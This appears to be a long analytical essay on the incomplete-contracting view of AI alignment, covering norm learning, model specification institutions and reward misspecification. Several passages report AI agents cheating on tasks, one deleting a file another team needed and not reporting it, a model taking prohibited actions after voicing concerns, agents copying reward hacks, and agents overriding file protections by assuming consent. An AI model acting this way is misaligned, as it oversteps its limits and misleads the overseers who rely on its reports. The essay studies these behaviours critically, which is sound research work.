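Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield distinguish norms from preferences. A preference, such as wanting one's vases unbroken, belongs to an individual, whereas a norm is a durable pattern that emerges when members of a group interact. Developers already train models on preferences by having people choose between pairs of answers, but a robot that learned only preferences could miss a norm. Suppose everyone in a village is privately happy to see hats in church but believes the others disapprove. A system that added up their preferences would classify hats as acceptable, but a visitor who wore one might still be treated coldly. Preferences can also result from norms, since people often decide what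 they want after considering how others would react.

In *Alignment is social*, a talk on the same theme, Hadfield gives the example of a model that is taught it is bad to draw only white men and is then asked for a picture of German soldiers in 1943. A human graphic designer would either have a good reason for casting the soldiers unexpectedly or ask what the picture was for. A history professor would want a different picture than Lin-Manuel Miranda, the creator of the musical *Hamilton*, would.

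Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield claim that norms do not reduce to preferences, though they accept that a full explanation of norms would start from what individuals perceive, value and do. Enough data about individuals, including what they expect of each other, might therefore predict a norm. But developers do not collect that kind of data when they ask someone which of two answers is better.

### When the norms have gaps too

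A legal code, like a contract, can never be complete, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay concedes. Laws and norms are ambiguous, leave gaps and conflict with each other, partly because rules have to be general to work as rules. Human groups deal with this through classification institutions, which determine what acts count as wrongful. In a small band, this may happen in conversation around a fire. Larger societies have courts and legislatures, and people will coordinate on their decisions only if the institutions are reasonably stable, clear and neutral.

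In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield left open whether robots would need legal institutions of their own. The essay argues that they will, because AI agents need answers as they act, faster than any court can give them. It proposes Model Specification Institutions, in which citizen assemblies, expert panels or juries would write standards for AI behaviour and publish examples of acceptable and unacceptable conduct. An agent could also send the institution a question while working and receive a ruling.

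For example, an AI agent might choose suppliers for a large retailer, and a local official might urge it to drop one that opposed the official's re-election. If the retailers' trade association had set up such an institution, its standard might require agents to ignore political pressure, which would settle the matter. But if the official accuses the supplier of unfair labour practices, the agent needs to know whether a court has confirmed the accusation and whether the labour rules are themselves in dispute. It could refer the case to a human jury, or to a model that predicts jury verdicts and is regularly checked against real ones.

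This is a reasonable answer to the objection, because a legal system can work without a ready answer for every case if someone can decide cases as they arise. But the agent must recognise that a case is doubtful, or it will never ask, and a model that stands in for a jury can be wrong in the same ways as any other learned objective. The institutions are also still only a proposal.

### Learning a norm that nobody states

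The main tests of these ideas come from papers that Gillian Hadfield co-wrote. The first tests concern "silly rules", which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) takes an example from the Awá people of Brazil, whose men make arrows with dark feathers and keep them warm in smoke. One man uses bright feathers and makes his arrows too long, and the others mock him. An AI system that copied only the features that make an arrow fly would break the group's rules.

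In their simulations, groups of 100 agents depend on bystanders to punish violations. Silly rules give members more chances to see whether bystanders will punish, and so whether the important rules are likely to be enforced. When members became unsure how many punishers there were, about 75 percent of groups with silly rules in nine out of ten interactions survived to the end of the run, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When punishers had become too rare for membership to be worthwhile, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members. Both benefits appeared only when silly rules placed little burden on members.

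*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) reports a related effect in agents that learned to forage by trial and error. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry to one on a poisonous berry helped the agents learn to punish violations and avoid the poison, although it raised the group's total reward only in the middle stages of learning. Both studies help explain why human groups have so many arbitrary norms, but the researchers supplied the rules, so neither study tested whether an AI system can discover them.

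*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with language models, using 48 norms that were unlikely to appear as norms in the models' training data. Some required a smiley face or exactly three paragraphs, and others an invented word, such as "plok" in place of "therefore".

Two models that knew the norm discussed difficult multiple-choice questions with a newcomer that did not. If the newcomer's last message followed the norm, the others shared their answers and reasoning. If it didn't, they replied only "No response." The newcomer mostly watched at first and took part more often as the 50 questions went on. Seeing the others' reasoning made its answers more accurate, which gave it an incentive to learn the norm.

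With only a record of its last ten discussions to go on, the newcomer largely failed to follow the norms, even when Wynn and colleagues used a frontier model. Its accuracy stayed below 30 percent. They then added a normative module, a separate component that edits the newcomer's message to fit the norm. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit rewrites the message to resemble past conversations, without stating a rule.
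- Infer + Edit first describes the rule and then applies it.
- Theory of Mind keeps track of what each member of the group seems to believe about the norm.
- Contrastive compares messages the group accepted with messages it rejected.

The modules helped considerably, but unevenly. Direct Edit worked best, with the newcomer following the norm in about 61 percent of its messages. With Infer + Edit, the rate was 63 percent on the model Gemma 4 31B but only 6 percent on the smaller Qwen3 8B. Results also varied by norm. With the modules, the newcomer included a required tick symbol 79 percent of the time but used the word "true" exactly twice only 6 percent of the time. Some of these failures probably reflect trouble with counting rather than with norms.

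Direct Edit succeeded without ever stating a rule, so the modules may have been copying style. To check, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members of the group habits that nobody enforced. The better a module followed the real norm, the more of these habits it also copied. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning symbol, and the module inferred that every message also needed a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". Modules designed to attend to sanctions also copied the habits, but somewhat less.

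Copying every habit is sensible when it has no downside, so Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and introduced habits that used up many of them, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. They told both the newcomer and the modules about the limit. A system that could distinguish the behaviour the group enforced from its other habits would have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm, but accuracy and norm-following fell steeply in nearly every condition. Both fell by more than 50 percent with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model used in the modules. Children also copy pointless actions, but earlier experiments found that they do so less when copying has a downside.

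These results count against the idea that current models can pick up a community's norms just by watching it. They are less decisive about the models' limits, because the newcomer was Gemma-3 4B, a small model, and it faced only one kind of task. The norms were also arbitrary by design, so the model could not guess them from their purpose, the way someone who had never seen a vase could work out that its owner would not want it broken. In addition, a refusal to reply gives very little information about what went wrong.

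### Breaking norms that models already know

Most norms that matter at work are familiar. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which Gray Swan ran on 20 models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, the highest rate (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Faisal describes one case that resembles the vase example, in which an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

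The low rates suggest that developers can get a model to respect many familiar norms without giving it an institution to consult. This weakens the case for having a model read norms as it acts, at least in ordinary situations. The high rates are harder to interpret, because a model that cheats may not recognise the norm, or may recognise it but give it too little weight. Some models clearly do the latter. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

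The behaviour of other agents can also influence an agent more than a sanction does, as it did for the newcomer in the debates. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. Nearly all copied a cheat labelled as accepted, which could mean they had correctly inferred a bad local norm. But most also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34 percent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

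## How later writers used and disputed the comparison

Later writers have tended to accept Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's diagnosis that rewards are incomplete in the way contracts are, but to change their remedy of drawing on law and norms. Some of these writers mean something quite different by "contract".

### What a language model agrees to

Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, including Gillian Hadfield, apply the comparison to language models in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025). They define a contract as a pair (*a*, *r*). The action *a* is a probability distribution over the model's possible responses, and the reward function *r*(*x*, *y*) scores a response *y* to a prompt *x*. For example, *r* might give higher scores to responses without hate speech.

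The user sees a response but not the distribution it came from, much as a principal in economics cannot observe an agent's effort. If a model produces hate speech once in a hundred responses, someone who reads a single response has a 99 percent chance of seeing none. But a developer is better placed than most employers because she can sample thousands of responses before releasing the model.

In the usual training method, *r* is learned from people's choices instead of written by hand. People compare two responses at a time, and a second model, the reward model, learns scores that predict which one they prefer. If *y*₁ and *y*₂ have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the reward model puts the chance that people prefer *y*₁ at *e*^*r*₁ / (*e*^*r*₁ + *e*^*r*₂), so scores of 2 and 1 mean a 73 percent chance.

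The formalism is weaker on how a contract comes about. According to Stanczak and colleagues, a user who types a prompt implicitly proposes a contract, and the model implicitly accepts it or rejects it by not converging on the desired output. Unlike a human agent, though, a language model cannot turn down a job for a better one. If failing to converge counts as rejection, "acceptance" just means that training worked, and the term does not distinguish a model that would not do something from one that could not. The timing is also odd, since the user proposes the contract after release but the model received its rewards during training. The rest of the argument does not depend on the idea of acceptance.

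Stanczak and colleagues also treat jailbreaking, in which a user's carefully worded prompt gets a model to produce something harmful, as the exploitation of a gap in the contract. This is right only when the reward model gives the harmful response a high score, which can be checked directly. If the score is low, the contract already covered the case, and the model failed to generalise to an unfamiliar prompt. Training on more varied prompts would then help, but a better reward would not help much. Jailbreaking also involves two principals, since the model gives the user what he wanted but breaks the developer's terms. The paper's other example, a model that writes long-winded answers because the reward model favours length, is a much clearer case of an incomplete reward.

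Stanczak and colleagues propose three kinds of remedies and deliberately leave out the technical details. The social remedies closely follow the original paper. A model needs to learn local norms so that it doesn't suggest an evening at a bar in a region that prohibits alcohol. It also needs to keep learning as norms change, since a model trained before the pandemic might still treat remote work as unprofessional.

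The economic remedies concern people who want different things. Stanczak and colleagues warn that one standard, Pareto efficiency, can protect an unfair status quo because it rules out any change that leaves someone worse off. In an invented example, one version of a model scores 90 for helpfulness to a majority group and 30 to a minority, while another scores 88 and 60. Moving to the second version is not a Pareto improvement because the majority loses 2 points. If the majority is 95 percent of users, the first version also has the higher average, 87 against 86.6. Stanczak and colleagues therefore suggest building other standards into the reward, such as the welfare of the worst-off group or the product of the groups' scores. The second version does better on both, with 60 against 30 on the first and 5,280 against 2,700 on the second. These standards are a sensible way to combine known preferences,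 but they do not supply a reward term that nobody thought of.

The contractual remedies add more text, some of it documentation for outsiders and some a written "constitution" of principles that a model uses to criticise and rewrite its own answers. A constitution also has gaps, because somebody has to decide what "harmful" means in a new case. The model's own understanding of the words fills these gaps, so the method is only as good as that understanding.

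Towards the end of their paper, Stanczak and colleagues call the metaphor a useful diagnosis but warn against taking it literally as a guide to solutions, because it suggests a deal between two clearly defined parties and leaves the designer in charge of completing the contract. They would rather ask who writes the terms, and they propose that affected communities help shape a model's behaviour through repeated rounds of feedback.

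### Firms, stakeholders and imagined bargains

In an earlier paper, *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020), LaCroix and Bengio restate Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's argument at length, including the causes of incompleteness, and accept it. They then apply the comparison in the other direction, asking what the people who regulate companies can learn from machine learning.

LaCroix and Bengio argue that something that maximises a quantity under fixed limits will push up to those limits. If a law caps a factory's emissions at 100 units and every unit emitted saves money, the factory will emit 100, even if the harm starts at 80. They reason that if repealing a law would raise a company's profits, the company is already at the limit of what that law allows. Lobbying suggests that many companies are. More rules would help only if they could define the boundary of acceptable conduct, and deep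 learning suggests they cannot. Neural networks overtook hand-written rules at tasks people do by intuition, such as translation, and the number of rules needed to reproduce a network exactly can grow exponentially with its number of layers. LaCroix and Bengio conclude that regulators should rely more on broad principles, which people interpret case by case.

The conclusion may be right, but the success of deep learning supports only half of it. That success shows that a learned function can represent something too complicated for rules, but not that the function is safe to maximise. A reward model learned from human choices has loopholes, just as a statute does. A broad principle is hard to exploit because a judge can look at the actual conduct afterwards, and the judge is the outside institution that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had in mind. LaCroix and Bengio concede that no machine can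 mechanically check compliance with such a principle. They also list no differences between companies and learning systems, although differences count against an analogy under the guidelines they adopt.

LaCroix later moved further from the incomplete-contracting framework in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), which cites it once, as one of several uses of economics in AI. He keeps the principal and the agent but denies that an artificial agent has values of its own. He distinguishes three sources of misalignment: the objective may be a poor proxy, people may be unable to see or verify what the system does, and the people affected may want different things.

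Predictive policing illustrates all of them. The stated aim is to reduce crime, but nobody can observe future crime, so the system learns from past arrests, which partly record where the police have been. It sends patrols back to the same neighbourhoods, where they make more arrests. Residents cannot inspect or correct the system, and a result that suits the police department may not suit them.

Incomplete contracting mainly explains why the proxy is poor. The conflict between residents and police is a more serious addition, because the definition of misspecification compares the reward with what "the relevant people" value, as if that were a single function *V*. If the police and the residents have different value functions, no reward can match both, however complete it is. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a problem of governance, and that the right question is whether a system is aligned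 enough, for whom, and what must be given up for it. Agreement on a fair procedure would help, he argues, but a fairly chosen objective can still be a bad proxy that nobody can check.

He claims that the degree of misalignment is impossible to measure for complex goals, because anyone with a good measure could have used it as the objective. This goes too far, since auditors without a formula for justice can still establish that a system keeps sending patrols to the wrong streets.

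Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, cite Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield only once, for the point that AI systems must follow and interpret human rules. Their contract is the agreement that everyone affected by a decision would reach if they could bargain with full information and unlimited time, rather than one between a designer and a machine. Since such bargaining is rarely practical, they argue that a system should choose between approximations that use few resources, such as following a rule, and those that use more, such as simulating the bargain. It should pick the one with the highest expected benefit, measured as the product of everyone's gains, after subtracting a penalty for the resources used.

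For instance, suppose that applying a rule costs 1 and simulating a bargain costs 5. In an ordinary case both lead to a benefit of 4, so the rule is better, by 3 to −1. In an unusual case the rule still gives 4 but the bargain finds a solution worth 16, so it pays to simulate, by 11 to 3. (The numbers are invented.)

Levine and colleagues tested this by prompting four language models with 240 stories about AI agents. In one, an agent must decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator nobody can reach. Half the stories were easy, meaning the rule and the bargain led to the same decision. In the hard half, breaking the rule would benefit everyone. Models told to follow rules used few words but did badly on the hard stories. Models told to simulate a bargain were almost always right but used the most words, and models told to choose a method fell in between.

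The high scores are less impressive than they look because the researchers labelled the right answers by asking what would benefit everyone, and in the bargaining prompt they told the models to look for the same thing. Every hard story also had the same right answer, which was to break the rule.

The proposal is still relevant to incomplete contracts because asking what the people concerned would have agreed to is one way to work out an implied term. For example, whoever put up a sign reading "emergency vehicles only" would presumably let through a doctor driving to an accident. But an agent that reasons this way can assume consent too easily, such as by deciding that the owner of a protected file would agree without asking them.

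### A theorem and a working method

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* reaches a similar diagnosis without citing Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield. Its main proposition rests on four assumptions: the quality of work has several dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the agent has limited effort to spend. The model also assumes diminishing returns and gives each dimension a weight in the agent's decisions. If the principal values dimension *i* at *w*ᵢ and the evaluation rewards it at *r*ᵢ, the agent acts as if its weight were *λr*ᵢ + (1 − *λ*)*w*ᵢ, where *λ* is between 0 and 1 and measures how far the evaluation, rather than the principal's real aims, drives the agent. For an unevaluated dimension, the weight is only (1 − *λ*)*w*ᵢ.

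The proposition states that the agent never puts more effort into an unevaluated dimension than the principal would like, that it puts in strictly less whenever the ideal and actual plans give every dimension some effort, and that the overall result is worse than it could have been. Suppose an agent has 10 units of effort to divide between the accuracy of a report, which someone checks, and its fairness, which nobody does. The principal values both equally, the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation gives accuracy a weight of 1:

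| *λ* | Effort on accuracy | Effort on fairness | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the ideal) | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 |

Some distortion is inevitable as long as *λ* is above zero, but the proposition doesn't specify how much. With these invented numbers, distortion reduces the total by about 5 percent when *λ* is 0.5. A developer can therefore gain a good deal by getting the model to give weight to the real aim, even if the evaluation stays the same.

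A second proposition adds a fifth assumption, that each new tool an agent can use creates new ways for tools to interact. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one dimension, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. With five checks per tool, coverage falls from 91 percent to 10 percent. The arithmetic is right, but the coverage figure gives every dimension equal weight, and most of the 4,950 pairs may hardly matter.

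The paper also gives an unconvincing answer to the objection that someone could evaluate the whole of an agent's work at once. It argues that a single score covers only a single dimension, but a single score can rise with every dimension of quality, as a good examiner's mark does, so that no dimension lacks a reward. The weights on the dimensions might still be wrong, but that is a different problem from leaving a dimension out.

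Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, call Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's 2019 paper "mostly a conceptual framework" and set out to supply a method that developers can use. They treat the choice of reward as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The designer moves first by choosing a reward. The language model then balances that reward against a penalty for straying from its original behaviour, which developers include to keep its writing fluent.

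Because of the penalty, a reward that matches the user's preferences may not be the best one. In one example, a model initially gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90 percent of the time and a neutral answer 10 percent of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the designer uses those values as the reward, the model gives the neutral answer 23 percent of the time. If the designer exaggerates the difference by using 0 and 3, the model gives it 69 percent of the time, and the user's expected value rises from 1.23 to 1.69.

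Unlimited exaggeration would produce gibberish that scores well, so Wang and colleagues cap the reward at *B*. They prove that the best capped reward gives *B* to every response the user values above a threshold and 0 to those below it. The threshold equals the average value the model ends up delivering. They estimate it from ten responses drawn from the original model, and they replace the jump at the threshold with a smooth curve.

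They tested the method with two language models of about 8 billion parameters, two sets of prompts and two existing techniques for steering a model as it writes. It achieved the highest average reward in all six combinations they reported. They left out the other two, in which the steering technique did not work even before they changed the reward. Some gains were small. With one technique, the average rose from 3.23 to 3.33 in one setting and from 2.97 to 3.29 in another. GPT-4 rated the new method's answers as good as or better than those from the unmodified techniques 67 percent of the time. That figure includes ties, so two equally good methods would also score above 50 percent.

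The method solves a real incentive problem, but not the problem of incomplete contracts. Wang and colleagues treat the learned reward model as the measure of what the user values, so their calculation leaves out anything the model omits. If the model omitted the vase in the robot's path, the vase would not affect the best threshold.

### Does the economics apply to AI at all?

A separate dispute concerns the whole economic literature on principals and agents. It began with a forecast by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that AI systems might gradually gain more influence over the future than people have. The economist Robin Hanson read this as an extremely large agency problem. Economists measure such problems by agency rents, roughly what an agent gains beyond the least she would have accepted for the job, and in their models these rents are typically modest. Hanson argued that those who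 consider AI radically different from the cases in this large literature bear the burden of argument.

Sceptics reply that the principal-agent literature is weak evidence about AI either way. Nearly all its models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. The accidents that worry AI researchers begin with an action nobody thought of, as when a machine told to make the oceans less acidic invents a catalyst that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. A model that excludes such actions cannot show that they are unlikely. Economists have built a few models with unaware principals, but the harm in them follows almost directly from assuming that unawareness. Hanson answers that ordinary employers are also unaware of many things, and that simple models, such as supply and demand, can still be useful.

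This objection affects some of the results that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow. Holmström and Milgrom's advice on weak incentives, for example, is useful only to a principal who can list the tasks she cannot measure. The objection does not affect Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's diagnosis, which starts from contingencies that nobody foresaw.

The literature also has very few models in which the agent is more capable than the principal. The diagnosis again holds, since a reward can differ from what people value however capable the system is, but greater capability probably makes the difference more harmful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models this directly. It compares an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes with an agent that knows nothing. For example, a robot running an untrained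 network falls over and does no harm, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to achieve it. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent brings about a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what she wants. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable. The result does not cover a designer who keeps revising the proxy or one who rewards actions directly.

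The objection is stronger against the proposed remedy. A very capable system would be better at predicting what a community will punish, but also better at finding acts that the community would not notice or understand.

Another complaint is that the models are brittle, so a small change in the assumptions can reverse the conclusion. Hanson regards this as a stock criticism that people could make of any theory, and he is right if it is used as a reason to ignore economics altogether. But it is a fair warning to anyone who applies a particular theorem to AI, and some of the borrowed results, such as the case for a fixed salary, do not hold there in the same form.

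The last objection, from AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, is that the models assume someone can enforce the contract, while courts and police might be unable to restrain an advanced AI system. One reply is that people would stop using systems they could not hold to a contract, but that assumes they would notice in time. A better reply is that people delegate to software by setting what it pursues, so the reward takes effect as the system's motivation and no court has to enforce it.

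For weakly strategic systems this reply is mostly right, provided that training instilled the intended reward. But strict enforcement makes an incomplete contract worse. A worker can see that a clause has led to an absurd result and ignore it, whereas the boat in the lagoon followed its terms exactly. Much of Armstrong's objection also doesn't apply to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's remedy, since they want to build the penalty for wrongdoing into the system rather than rely on a court to impose it. The objection does apply to their suggestion that people might have to pay a strongly strategic system to give up its first reward, because someone would still have to make the system keep its side of the bargain after it had been paid.
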